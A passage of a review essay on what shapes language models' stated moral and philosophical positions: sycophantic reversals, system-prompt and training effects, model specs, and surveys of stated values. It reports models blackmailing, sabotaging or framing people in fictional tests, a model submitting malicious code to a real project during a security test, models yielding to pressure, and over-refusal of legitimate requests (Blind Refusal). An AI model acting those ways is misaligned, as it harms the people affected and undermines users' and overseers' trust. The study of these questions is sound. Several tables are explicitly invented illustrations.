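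Two of the reversals occurred in all three runs. One dilemma, from Sophocles, asks whether an envoy should deceive an abandoned veteran to get his bow and end a war. All three models first approved of the deception, but Llama changed its answer after the counterargument that deceiving the man again would repeat the original injustice. The other dilemma concerns two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. Qwen first said that people should judge that driver more harshly, but after the counterargument it said that they should not.

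The author points out that whether a model holds firm or changes its answer may just reflect how agreeable it is, but suggests that pressure alone would have caused more reversals, spread over more of the dilemmas. That is a reasonable guess, though pressure would also have the most effect where a model was already close to undecided. Each dilemma had one counterargument and no weaker version for comparison, so the test can't distinguish the effect of a good argument from that of a confident tone.

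Comparing a sound argument with a flawed one would help here, as it would with compatibilism, but the experiment also needs two controls, one that only repeats the question and one that objects without giving a reason. The percentages below are invented.

| What the user says next | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Asks the same question again | 5% |
| Objects without giving a reason | 20% |
| Gives an argument with a hidden flaw | 25% |
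| Gives a sound argument of the same length and tone | 45% |

With these results, disagreement alone would account for 15 percentage points of change, the presence of any argument for another 5, and the quality of the argument for the remaining 20. A model that changed its answer equally often in the last three rows would be yielding to pressure, even if its explanations sounded thoughtful.

Debates between models raise the same problem. A forum user had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 debate moral realism by copying their replies back and forth until Claude, which had argued against realism, conceded. GPT-5 may have had the better arguments, or Claude may have been readier to concede. Repeating the debate with the sides swapped would help to show which. If Claude also conceded when defending realism, its original concession would be little evidence for realism.

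An instruction can change a model's position without any argument. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a test that uses system prompts to push models towards deontology or consequentialism. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ethical leaning the most. Across model families, models instructed to think in terms of rules became much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments. Consequentialist instructions had a weaker effect.

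A model that adopts a view when instructed to is doing what many operators want, so this is not a failure of reasoning. But it complicates tests of persuasion, because the system prompt can affect which arguments change a model's answers. Researchers testing how a model responds to arguments should therefore run the same debate under several system prompts, including an empty one.

### Which questions get stable answers

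Models answer most consistently when the options differ greatly in value. Their broad priorities, such as how they rank whole categories of outcomes, changed little between writing tasks. GPT-4o also chose consistently between money and a car when the sum was well above or below $3,000. Answers on which nearly all models agree seem stable too, at least when researchers change the option letters.

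Answers are much less stable on close calls, such as neighbouring versions on a ladder, rankings within a category, and the exact number of lives a model would trade for another. A study can report which way a model leans on such questions, but a precise figure will often depend on the wording and the task.

Answers to contested moral questions fall in between, and their stability depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol held their positions on killing one to save five, but GPT-6 Luna did not.

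Controversy alone doesn't predict instability very well. On the ladders, models with reasoning on were least coherent about personal freedom (39%) and religion (43%) and most coherent about life and species (89%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But the religion score comes from only one ladder and the freedom score from three. GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning on also scored 86% on global politics, which is surely controversial too. In the 2026 replication, a single ranking predicted models' choices better on religion (98.6%) than on any other subject.

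On abstract questions, how stable an answer is depends heavily on which options the researcher offers. Several models chose compatibilism when it was listed but abstained when that was an option. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem has been more stable across runs, and most models still chose it when the prize fell to $1,001. The answer is repeatable, but giving it after the reasons for it have gone does not show a coherent view of rational choice.

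## How training produces the leanings

A leaning towards compatibilism could enter a model during pretraining, when developers teach it to hold a conversation, or when they train it towards responses that raters prefer. To find out which stage produced the leaning, researchers need copies of the model saved at several points in its training, but companies rarely release these for their strongest models. The clearest experiments therefore use small open models. These experiments mostly measure views on politics and everyday ethics, so applying their results to free will or Newcomb's problem takes some guesswork.

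### What the pretraining text predicts

In pretraining, developers adjust a model to reduce a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a share q(a) of the passages about free will reach conclusion a, and the model gives that conclusion the probability p(a). The average penalty is

penalty = −Σ_a q(a) × log p(a)

and it is smallest when p(a) equals q(a) for every conclusion. If 60% of the passages defended compatibilism, 20% libertarianism and 20% no free will, an ideal base model would continue such passages in the same proportions.

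Pretraining alone should therefore produce a range of answers that leans towards the view people write about most. A later step must make a common answer nearly universal, whether that step is further training or just software that always picks the most probable token.

The language of a question affects which training text is relevant to the answer. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. If company policy were the main influence, each model's answers should have varied less across languages. Pretraining text is the obvious explanation, though post-training examples also differ between languages.

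Some leanings appear in models from different countries, which is hard to attribute to developers' wishes. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese models, based on ratings of how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce and euthanasia. The cause could be shared English-language text or training on the output of American chatbots.

An American slant can also appear without much post-training. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examines GPT-3 as of 2021, before extensive fine-tuning and safety training, and finds that the model's output could already invert or overwrite values in culturally predictable ways.

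### Fine-tuning on example conversations

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what post-training adds. It tracked the positions of four small Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, and then preference training, in which it learns to favour one response over another.

The researchers took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. At each saved point in training, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. Averaging over a topic gives the model's probability of each stance, from which they calculated two measures:

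- Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a stage minus its probability at the start.
- Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point (within the 95% confidence interval).

Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' positions, in a direction that depended on the training examples. The researchers compared WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, with Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and responses. The last column below shows the change in the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration.

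| Examples | Stances in the examples | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 72% neutral | Neutral answers up 38 points |
| Alpaca | 67% supportive | Supportive answers up 15 points, neutral up 1 |

The shift under WildChat was nearly complete after 9% of training. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a view on immigration. Training on WildChat also gave a model from a different company some of GPT-3.5's caution, which is one way models from rival developers can end up with similar positions.

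Part of the change from the base model may reflect learning to answer questions. The researchers had to add "Response:" after each question for the base model, and some of its continuations may have been neutral only because they went off topic. The comparison between WildChat and Alpaca is cleaner, since both versions started from the same base model and learned to answer questions. But it mostly shows a difference in how readily the model takes a side, not that fine-tuning can change its position on immigration from support to opposition.

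### Training on preferred responses

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer and uses its predictions as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. SimPO is a simpler version of DPO that does not compare the model with the version from before this training.

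The researchers report "minimal to no value drift" with two popular preference datasets, but their figures for one of them, UltraFeedback, suggest that this claim is too strong. The table gives the change in supportive answers, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Support rose in all nine cases, and the largest rise was bigger than Alpaca's on immigration. The small DPO figures also leave out a fall of 10 to 13 points in neutral answers. On immigration and climate change, most of those answers became opposition. Supervised fine-tuning still caused the largest shift reported for a single topic, but the effect of preference training was not negligible.

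The researchers suggest that preference training usually has little effect on a model's positions because paired responses tend to take the same stance and differ in tone or length. To test this, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a value and one that opposed it. In one experiment they marked the supportive responses as preferred, and in another they marked the opposing ones.

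Even with this clear contrast, PPO changed the Llama model's support for immigration by no more than two points. DPO greatly increased support when the preferred responses were supportive, but it moved the model only part of the way in the other direction. SimPO had a smaller effect, raising support by 15 points in the supportive version.

#### Why the starting point matters

PPO balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r(a) is the reward for answer a and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

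new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^(r(a)/β)

where the results are rescaled to add up to 1. DPO aims at the same result by a different route. Suppose a model starts at 60% compatibilism, 20% libertarianism and 20% no free will, and raters slightly prefer compatibilist replies because they sound balanced. If the extra reward equals β, compatibilism rises to 80%. If it is twice β, compatibilism reaches 92%. A view that starts at 5% would reach only 28% with the same extra reward.

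Preference training can therefore turn a leaning in the pretraining text into near-unanimity, but it has much less effect on a view that the model rarely expresses. Shi and Haupt's imitated philosophers became more alike after DPO, which fits this pattern. But the formula describes ideal training, and nobody seems to have measured whether, or how much, raters prefer compatibilist replies.

The models in *Value Drifts* have at most 8 billion parameters, and their training was far simpler than the training companies use. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety behaviour, so the influence of supervised fine-tuning may not be limited to small models.

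### Training a preference, or just asking for it

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) deliberately trained models to prefer one value over another. They used GPT-4o to write 12,000 two-option dilemmas that set honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, or autonomy against honesty. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework.

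The researchers first asked GPT-5-mini to choose without guidance, then told it which value to prioritise. These are the percentages of its choices in English that favoured the first-named value.

| Preference | No instruction | Told to have this preference |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over justice | 56.8% | 85.8% |
| Justice over honesty | 43.2% | 72.8% |
| Justice over autonomy | 69.5% | 98.8% |
| Autonomy over justice | 30.5% | 99.2% |
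| Honesty over autonomy | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Autonomy over honesty | 30.0% | 98.0% |

The table shows that instructions can overturn the model's biases in two of the three conflicts, although Agarwal and Choudhury conclude that instructions alone "cannot overturn entrenched biases even in GPT-5-mini". One sentence in the prompt raised the model's preference for autonomy over honesty from 30% to 98%. Instructions worked less well for honesty against justice, especially in Hindi, where telling the model to prefer honesty lowered that preference from 64.5% to 61.8%. Across all five languages and both directions, the model followed the instruction 89% of the time.

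The researchers trained two much smaller Llama models, which initially tended to pick whichever option came first. After five passes through 3,200 examples, the models chose the intended option more than 98% of the time on new machine-written dilemmas and more than 90% on 60 human-written ones. They did this without any instruction about which value to prefer.

These results don't show that training works better than instructions, because the two methods were tested on different models. The labels may also favour training. In the homework dilemma, the teenager is torn between honesty and being fair. The second option sounds like justice but is labelled autonomy. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn how the people and programs that made them tend to assign labels, but an instruction alone doesn't provide that information.

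#### Reversing a trained preference

The researchers also tried to reverse the preference without retraining. They subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's weights to get the change that training had made:

Δ = θ_trained − θ_base

Applying −Δ to the base model produced gibberish, because Δ also contained what the model had learned about answering in the right format. To isolate that part, the researchers averaged the changes from two models with opposite preferences on another conflict. The opposite preferences should roughly cancel, leaving the part for following instructions. They removed this part from Δ, reversed what remained and added the instruction part back. The larger Llama model then kept at least 97% of the accuracy of full training in nearly every case.

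But the preferences did not combine. If a person puts honesty before justice and justice before autonomy, we expect them to put honesty before autonomy. Adding together the changes for the first two preferences gave a model that chose almost at random between honesty and autonomy. The training seems to have produced a separate tendency for each conflict. A developer who loads several preferences in this way can't assume that the model will rank its values consistently.

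### Written principles and contested questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models on written principles, which are mostly about how to handle a dispute rather than how to settle it. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no consensus, and OpenAI wants its models to be objective. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also included the principle that "no topic is off limits".

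These principles could explain why a chatbot avoids taking a side on free will, but not why it picks compatibilism when a researcher makes it choose. Neither company's rule of balance favours that answer, and models from companies with quite different principles also choose it.

A rule of balance can also leave it unclear what a model should do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user needs a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

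Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the value whose scores varied more. For example, if six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

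#### Rules that conflict

Three language models checked whether replies from five OpenAI models followed the April 2025 Model Spec. All five replies failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed with one another. If five different replies all break the rules, the rules may conflict with one another.

One request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One reply stressed fairness and another the market, and both failed the objectivity check. It is hard to see what an objective answer would be, since any advice on what a company should charge depends on what the adviser values. Trolley problems raise the same difficulty when the user insists on an answer.

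Some of these failures may be errors by the judges. The three judges agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), and one flagged 48% of replies while the other two flagged about 36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the judges reading the principles differently, which supports their point that the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

#### Habits that differ by developer

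When principles left the choice open, models from the same developer often expressed similar values:

- Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity.
- OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence.
- Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking.

On business effectiveness and a few other values, models differed greatly, but not by developer.

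These patterns come only from requests that the researchers selected because models disagreed about them, so the differences are probably smaller in ordinary use. Claude 4 Opus labeled the values each reply expressed, and the tested models are now old. The researchers say pretraining data, post-training data and written principles could all be responsible. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because models from different companies differ in all three.

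### How far the training spreads

A developer who trains a value into a model needs it to guide the model's behaviour in situations the training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things, and the researchers considered three explanations. Training meant to encourage good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

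The researchers think the third explanation is largely right. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which also fits the view that post-training selects a persona. They then trained a base model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and left the rest of its training unchanged. The finished model misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations.

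The researchers also compared several kinds of example responses, with these results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

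Showing the model thousands of good choices helped much less than showing it good choices with reasons. The advice examples reached the same rate with about a twenty-eighth of the text. They were also less like the test, because they put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. The quality of the advice was essential. Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

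Good behaviour on the test did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The model trained on advice did best on a separate, broader assessment.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recite the constitution without taking on its values.

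This research measured misconduct, but two of its findings are also relevant to philosophical positions. If a model relies on pretraining wherever post-training doesn't cover a situation, its forced choice between three views of free will may mostly reflect the pretraining text, since developers have little reason to train it on that choice. And if 3 million tokens of advice can change how a model acts as an agent, other training on everyday conversations could also have effects that its designers never checked for.

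### Does harmlessness training turn models against nihilism?

Training chatbots to be harmless might inadvertently make them reject bleak philosophical views. An informal test of this from 2025, with a few additions in April 2026, focused on nihilism, the view that nothing matters. It used 20 to 30 prompts on several models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4.

When the prompt asked for rational, unbiased reasoning about what matters, the models named suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. When the options were deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics and nihilism, they favoured consequentialism. The tester considered harmlessness training as an explanation, because it sounds nicer to say that suffering matters than that nothing does, but found several reasons to doubt it:

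- The bare question "Does anything matter?" got more nihilistic or existentialist answers.
- The models argued for nihilism at length when asked to.
- Dolphin Mistral, a model with so few restrictions that it explains how to build a bomb, gave much the same answers as the others.
- Harmlessness training doesn't obviously explain why models mention consciousness, or why they prefer consequentialism to an ethics of duty or character.

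The replies to the question asked without added context are the most useful evidence here. A strong trained aversion to nihilism should show up in short prompts as well as long ones. The arguments that models wrote for nihilism are weak evidence, because a model can argue for a view on request and still reject it when asked for its own answer.

Dolphin Mistral is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Its developers made it less likely to refuse requests, but that doesn't necessarily change its other leanings. It could also have learned those leanings from other chatbots' replies, as Llama did from WildChat. Testing a base model would be better, as the tester acknowledges, though base models are hard to question.

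The prompts may have pushed the models towards consequentialism. People who write about being rational and weighing evidence in ethics are often utilitarians, so those words could lead a model towards utilitarian answers. But a few shorter prompts without such wording got similar answers. When asked to reply as an average philosopher, a model seemed to give more weight to justice and virtue, but only in a couple of cases.

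Pretraining explains at least as well as harmlessness training why models say that suffering matters, because most ethical traditions agree that it does. It is less clear why they prefer consequentialism. If models averaged what philosophers have written, the works of Aristotle and Kant should have moved their answers towards virtue and duty.

### Why models from one company can disagree

The World Values Survey allows a broader comparison between developers. Researchers often reduce its answers to two scales, shown in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put basic security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to individual choice.

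*The Economist* put 25 models through the survey in June 2026. According to Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, most of them landed in the self-expression half of the map, and many were far from most countries' populations. But the models were also far from one another:

- Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from an American and a Chinese company, were neighbours at the self-expression end.
- GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place.
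- DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the scale from traditional to secular.
- Grok stood apart from the others, on the traditional side.

The two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, show that a developer's name or country is not enough to predict a model's answers. Tunguz, an investor, attributes the gap between them to different post-training. He attributes the similarity between GPT-4o and R1 to shared training text and similar raters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't confirm them. V4 Flash was also pretrained separately from R1, so post-training is only one of the things that changed.

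Two models in the same place on the map may still disagree on many questions, because each position summarises many answers in two numbers. A model's place may also change with the language of the survey, given what Han and Liu found.

### Intended and unintended loading

Training can produce a leaning that nobody intended. Claude's emphasis on ethical responsibility was probably intended, since it matches the character Anthropic has described in writing. Training on WildChat made Llama neutral on immigration, but the people who collected those conversations were not trying to make models neutral. The support for immigration that Alpaca produced was also accidental.

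Training can also fail to instill the values a developer intends. All five OpenAI models in the study by Zhang and colleagues refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a breach of OpenAI's rule about presenting views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, but the models may have been following its rule on factual accuracy. Either way, we could not have predicted the models' behavior from the written principles alone.

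We can show that a leaning was intended only with a document or dataset that called for it before training. No such evidence has been found for compatibilism, one-boxing or the preference for growth over connection in advice. If training produced these leanings, they are more likely to be side effects.

### What would show the cause

A controlled test of what causes a leaning starts with one model and changes one thing. Comparing finished models from two companies can't identify the cause, because the models differ in their training text, size, raters and the principles used to train them.

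Suppose researchers want to know whether raters' preference for compromise makes models choose compatibilism. They could train copies of one model on three sets of paired responses to the same prompts. In the first set, the preferred response reconciles two opposing views; in the second, it takes a side; in the third, the responses differ only in style. None of the prompts would mention free will, so the models could not memorise an answer. The percentages below are invented.

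| Training | Chooses compatibilism |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Preferred responses differ only in style | 66% |
| Preferred responses take a side | 58% |
| Preferred responses reconcile the views | 81% |

Training on compromise raises support for compatibilism by 21 points, but training on style also raises it by 6, so the effect of compromise is about 15 points. The researchers would need to train several copies on each set, with different random starting conditions, to rule out luck as the cause of such a gap. They should also offer "cannot say" as an option, to see whether the training changed the models' position on free will or only how readily they choose one.

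Testing the influence of pretraining takes more work, since it means training a model on altered text before it learns to hold a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues came close to this with their stories about well-behaved AIs. But they trained their comparison model without the stories, so part of the improvement could have come from extra training on any stories. Training the comparison model on the same amount of fiction about something else would rule that out. For free will, researchers could train one copy of a base model on essays by libertarians and another on equally long and well-written essays by compatibilists, then give both copies identical post-training. If the two finished models disagreed, the difference would have to come from the essays.

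## Whether stated positions carry over into advice and action

Training Claude Sonnet 4 to give users good advice also improved its conduct as an agent, so a model's words and its conduct can be connected. But most of the positions covered so far are survey answers that had no consequences. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives models psychological tests, warns that results on moral tests do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs.

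A survey answer is good evidence of a value if respondents who give it behave differently from those who don't. A simple measure of this is

predictive value = P(act | states the position) − P(act | does not state it)

Suppose 80% of the models that call lying wrong refuse to write a fake product review, compared with 50% of the other models. A model's stated position on lying then has a predictive value of 30 percentage points. If 80% of each group refuses, the predictive value is zero. Most models that call lying wrong still act consistently with that position, but knowing their position doesn't help us predict whether they will refuse.

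It also matters what kind of behaviour the researchers look at. Take a worker who pads an expense claim:

- The model states a judgment when someone asks whether it is right to report the worker.
- It gives advice when a user writes, "My colleague is padding receipts. What should I do?"
- It acts when it is processing the claims itself, finds the false receipts, and either emails the finance department or carries on.

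A model could judge that reporting is right, advise the user to check the receipts first, and send no email because its operator has not authorised one. Those responses don't conflict, so a mismatch between judgment and action is not always a failure to live up to a value.

### Three questions about the same crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares a model's moral judgment with its prediction of what people do and its statement of what it would do. In each prompt, someone witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault committed by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or family member. Each crime has four levels of severity. The frauds, for example, range from padding expenses by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. With variations in wording, these combinations produced 432 prompts for each of the three questions. Six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and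 GPT-5 mini, answered yes or no and gave a reason.

| Question | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% |
| Do people report it? | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% |

In one example, the witness's best friend breaks into a house to steal valuables. o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but it predicted that people would not report the friend, out of loyalty. In general, the models predicted that people would report strangers much more readily than relatives, but relationships made little difference to the models' answers about what is right or what they would do themselves.

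Thinking that people often fail to do what is right is not inconsistent, although the researchers describe the gap between the second answer and the other two as an inconsistency. The more useful result is that a model's stated decision closely follows its stated judgment.

The wording may have contributed to that result. The wrongdoer is always "their" friend or parent, meaning the witness's, but the last question is "Do you report it?" A model could reasonably answer as an outsider with no tie to the wrongdoer, who would have little reason to weigh loyalty. A fairer version would begin, "You see your best friend breaking into a house."

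Some models also fit the pattern less well. About 18% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to "Do you report it?" were unusable, compared with under 1% of its answers to the other two questions. The researchers mostly blame technical errors, but those should have affected all three questions, so some of the unusable answers may have been objections to the idea that DeepSeek could witness a crime. Of the four versions of the open model OLMo tested, one answered that reporting was right in 77% of cases but that it would report in only 61%. For another, the figures were 84% and 53%.

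In any case, "Do you report it?" asks for a stated intention. No model reported anybody, and none had a friend to lose.

### From general values to particular choices

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes and colleagues (2024) found that the general values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed did not predict their verdicts on particular cases, and called this hypocrisy. They used two tests based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The test of general values asks how relevant each concern is to deciding what is right, and the other describes specific violations and asks how wrong they are.

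"Hypocrisy" is too strong a word for this evidence. Claude 2.1 gave the same answer to many items, and an answer that never varies can't predict anything. Both tests also ask for moral judgments, whereas we usually call people hypocrites for what they do.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied models' advice rather than their verdicts. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten values, such as self-direction, security, benevolence and power. The models then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice. Each question offered four courses of action, each expressing a different value. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, which gave a second profile to compare with its questionnaire results.

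The two profiles correlated only weakly, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests, so the models were about as inconsistent as the people. Four of the models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time when told which value to look for, so ignorance of what the values mean doesn't explain the mismatch.

But a correlation across ten values is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be quite strong or absent.

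Many of the choices may also have depended on how sensible the options were. All ten models had almost identical profiles on the Reddit questions (correlations of 0.99 or more), and the average person's profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model's. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote one action for every value in each situation. An action written to express power will often be bad advice, for instance when a parent asks how to comfort a child. If people and models both avoided the bad advice, their profiles would match each other and differ from their questionnaire answers, whatever they valued. The researchers could check this by having people rate how sensible each action is and comparing only actions with similar ratings.

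### Helping people to get round unjust rules

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, separates two abilities that the word "ethical" can cover. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence is the disposition to act on them. Someone can know the right thing to do and not do it, or do it without being able to explain why.

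Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested a kind of advice where the two might separate. A user asks for help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. For example, a journalist wants to get round an authoritarian government's censorship, or a tenant wants to evade a housing policy that discriminates against families. The rules had one of four defects:

- The body that made the rule had no right to.
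- The rule itself was unfair, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Somebody was applying a sound rule unfairly, for instance retroactively.
- The rule was sound, but the user had a compelling reason to break it.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, including about 200 controls in which the rule was just. Automated checks rejected cases where a reasonable person could defend the supposedly unjust rule, and cases where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations without a system prompt. GPT-5.4 classified the replies without being told which model had written them. A reply counted as help only if it contained practical steps for breaking the rule. Replies that only offered sympathy or suggested seeing a lawyer counted as refusals.

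| | Helped with defective rules | Helped with just rules |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all requests | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| All models, requests needing no dangerous knowledge | 40.4% | about 7% |
| Grok 4, all requests | 58.0% | 33.5% |

Models therefore distinguished between good and bad rules, but they refused three-quarters of the requests where the researchers thought help was justified. The five GPT-5.4 configurations were the strictest, helping in only 8% to 11% of cases with defective rules. The full-sized GPT-5.4 helped about as often with reasoning (9.7%) as without it (9.9%).

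Pattison and colleagues describe Grok 4 as more permissive but no better at telling defective rules from just ones. The second claim depends on the measure. The gap between how often Grok helped with defective rules and with just ones was 24.5 percentage points, slightly larger than the average of 20.4. But its odds of helping were only about 2.7 times higher for a defective rule than for a just one, compared with 7.4 times for all the models together. The researchers thought Claude and Gemini did best overall.

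Safety concerns explain part of the refusal rate. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the requests about defective rules because a helpful answer would need knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system. Lazar writes that the cases involved no prospect of harm, a stronger claim than the paper supports. But models also refused about 60% of the requests that passed the check.

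#### Did the models know the rules were bad?

GPT-5.4 also recorded whether each reply discussed the rule's defect. It found such discussion in 57.5% of all replies about defective rules and in 56.5% of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is bad and refuse anyway.

A rough calculation from their percentages suggests that discussing the defect did little to predict whether a model would help. Models helped in about 26% of the replies that discussed it and 23% of those that didn't. These figures pool all 18 configurations, so they could hide a stronger link within some of them. GPT-5.4 was also more likely than human reviewers to count a reply as discussing the defect, which would make any real link look weaker.

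A reply counted as discussing a rule's defect if it treated the rule's authority as an open question, even if it decided in the rule's favour. The count therefore includes replies that may not agree the defect exists. To show that models refuse to help even when they judge a rule illegitimate, the researchers would need to ask each model in a separate conversation whether the rule deserves obedience, then check whether it helps users get around the rules it condemned.

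A model that condemned a rule might still have a reason to refuse to help, because it has only the user's account, and a real user could leave out facts that justify the rule. The requests in the experiment gave enough detail to settle the matter, but a model might follow a general policy of caution because it usually can't check what users tell it. That policy would itself express a value, one that a survey about unjust laws could easily miss.

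Lazar blames post-training, and thinks OpenAI's Model Spec makes the GPT models too deferential to authority. This is plausible, since the GPT models behaved so much alike, but the experiment compared only finished models, so it can't identify the cause.

#### A case of action

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI replayed the scenario for an analysis published that October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, though when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

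### Values in real conversations

Experiments do not establish how models behave when ordinary users ask for help. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations people had with Claude over eight days in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgment than on fact. Claude models then labelled the values expressed in each reply. A value was any stated or unstated consideration of what is good or appropriate that seemed to shape the reply. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

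The most common values were about doing the job well: helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Other values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. In the rest, it stayed neutral, suggested another way of looking at things, or had no clear values to respond to. When it was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. The researchers leave open whether this is good responsiveness or flattery.

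Moral nihilism was among the values Claude resisted most strongly, but strong resistance usually came when users were trying to get harmful or explicit material. A user may write that nothing really matters in order to get hacking instructions, for example. Claude would then be refusing the request, and its refusal would not show what it says about nihilism in a philosophical discussion. The resistance may therefore be only weak evidence for the suspicion that harmlessness training turns models against nihilism.

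The study is also limited because Claude models produced its value labels and may too readily identify helpfulness in Claude's replies, although human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels. The study did not survey the same models, so it can't show whether a Claude model that ranks honesty first in a questionnaire is more honest in conversation.

Anthropic published a follow-up in July 2026 that compares models and languages. According to The Decoder, it covers 309,815 conversations from May 2026, split evenly between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and across 20 languages. The researchers reduced thousands of values to four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Claude's place on these scales varied by model and language. The scales mostly describe how a model helps, so two models could be equally warm and cautious and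 still give opposite advice about whether to report a friend.

### Whether the advice changes users' minds

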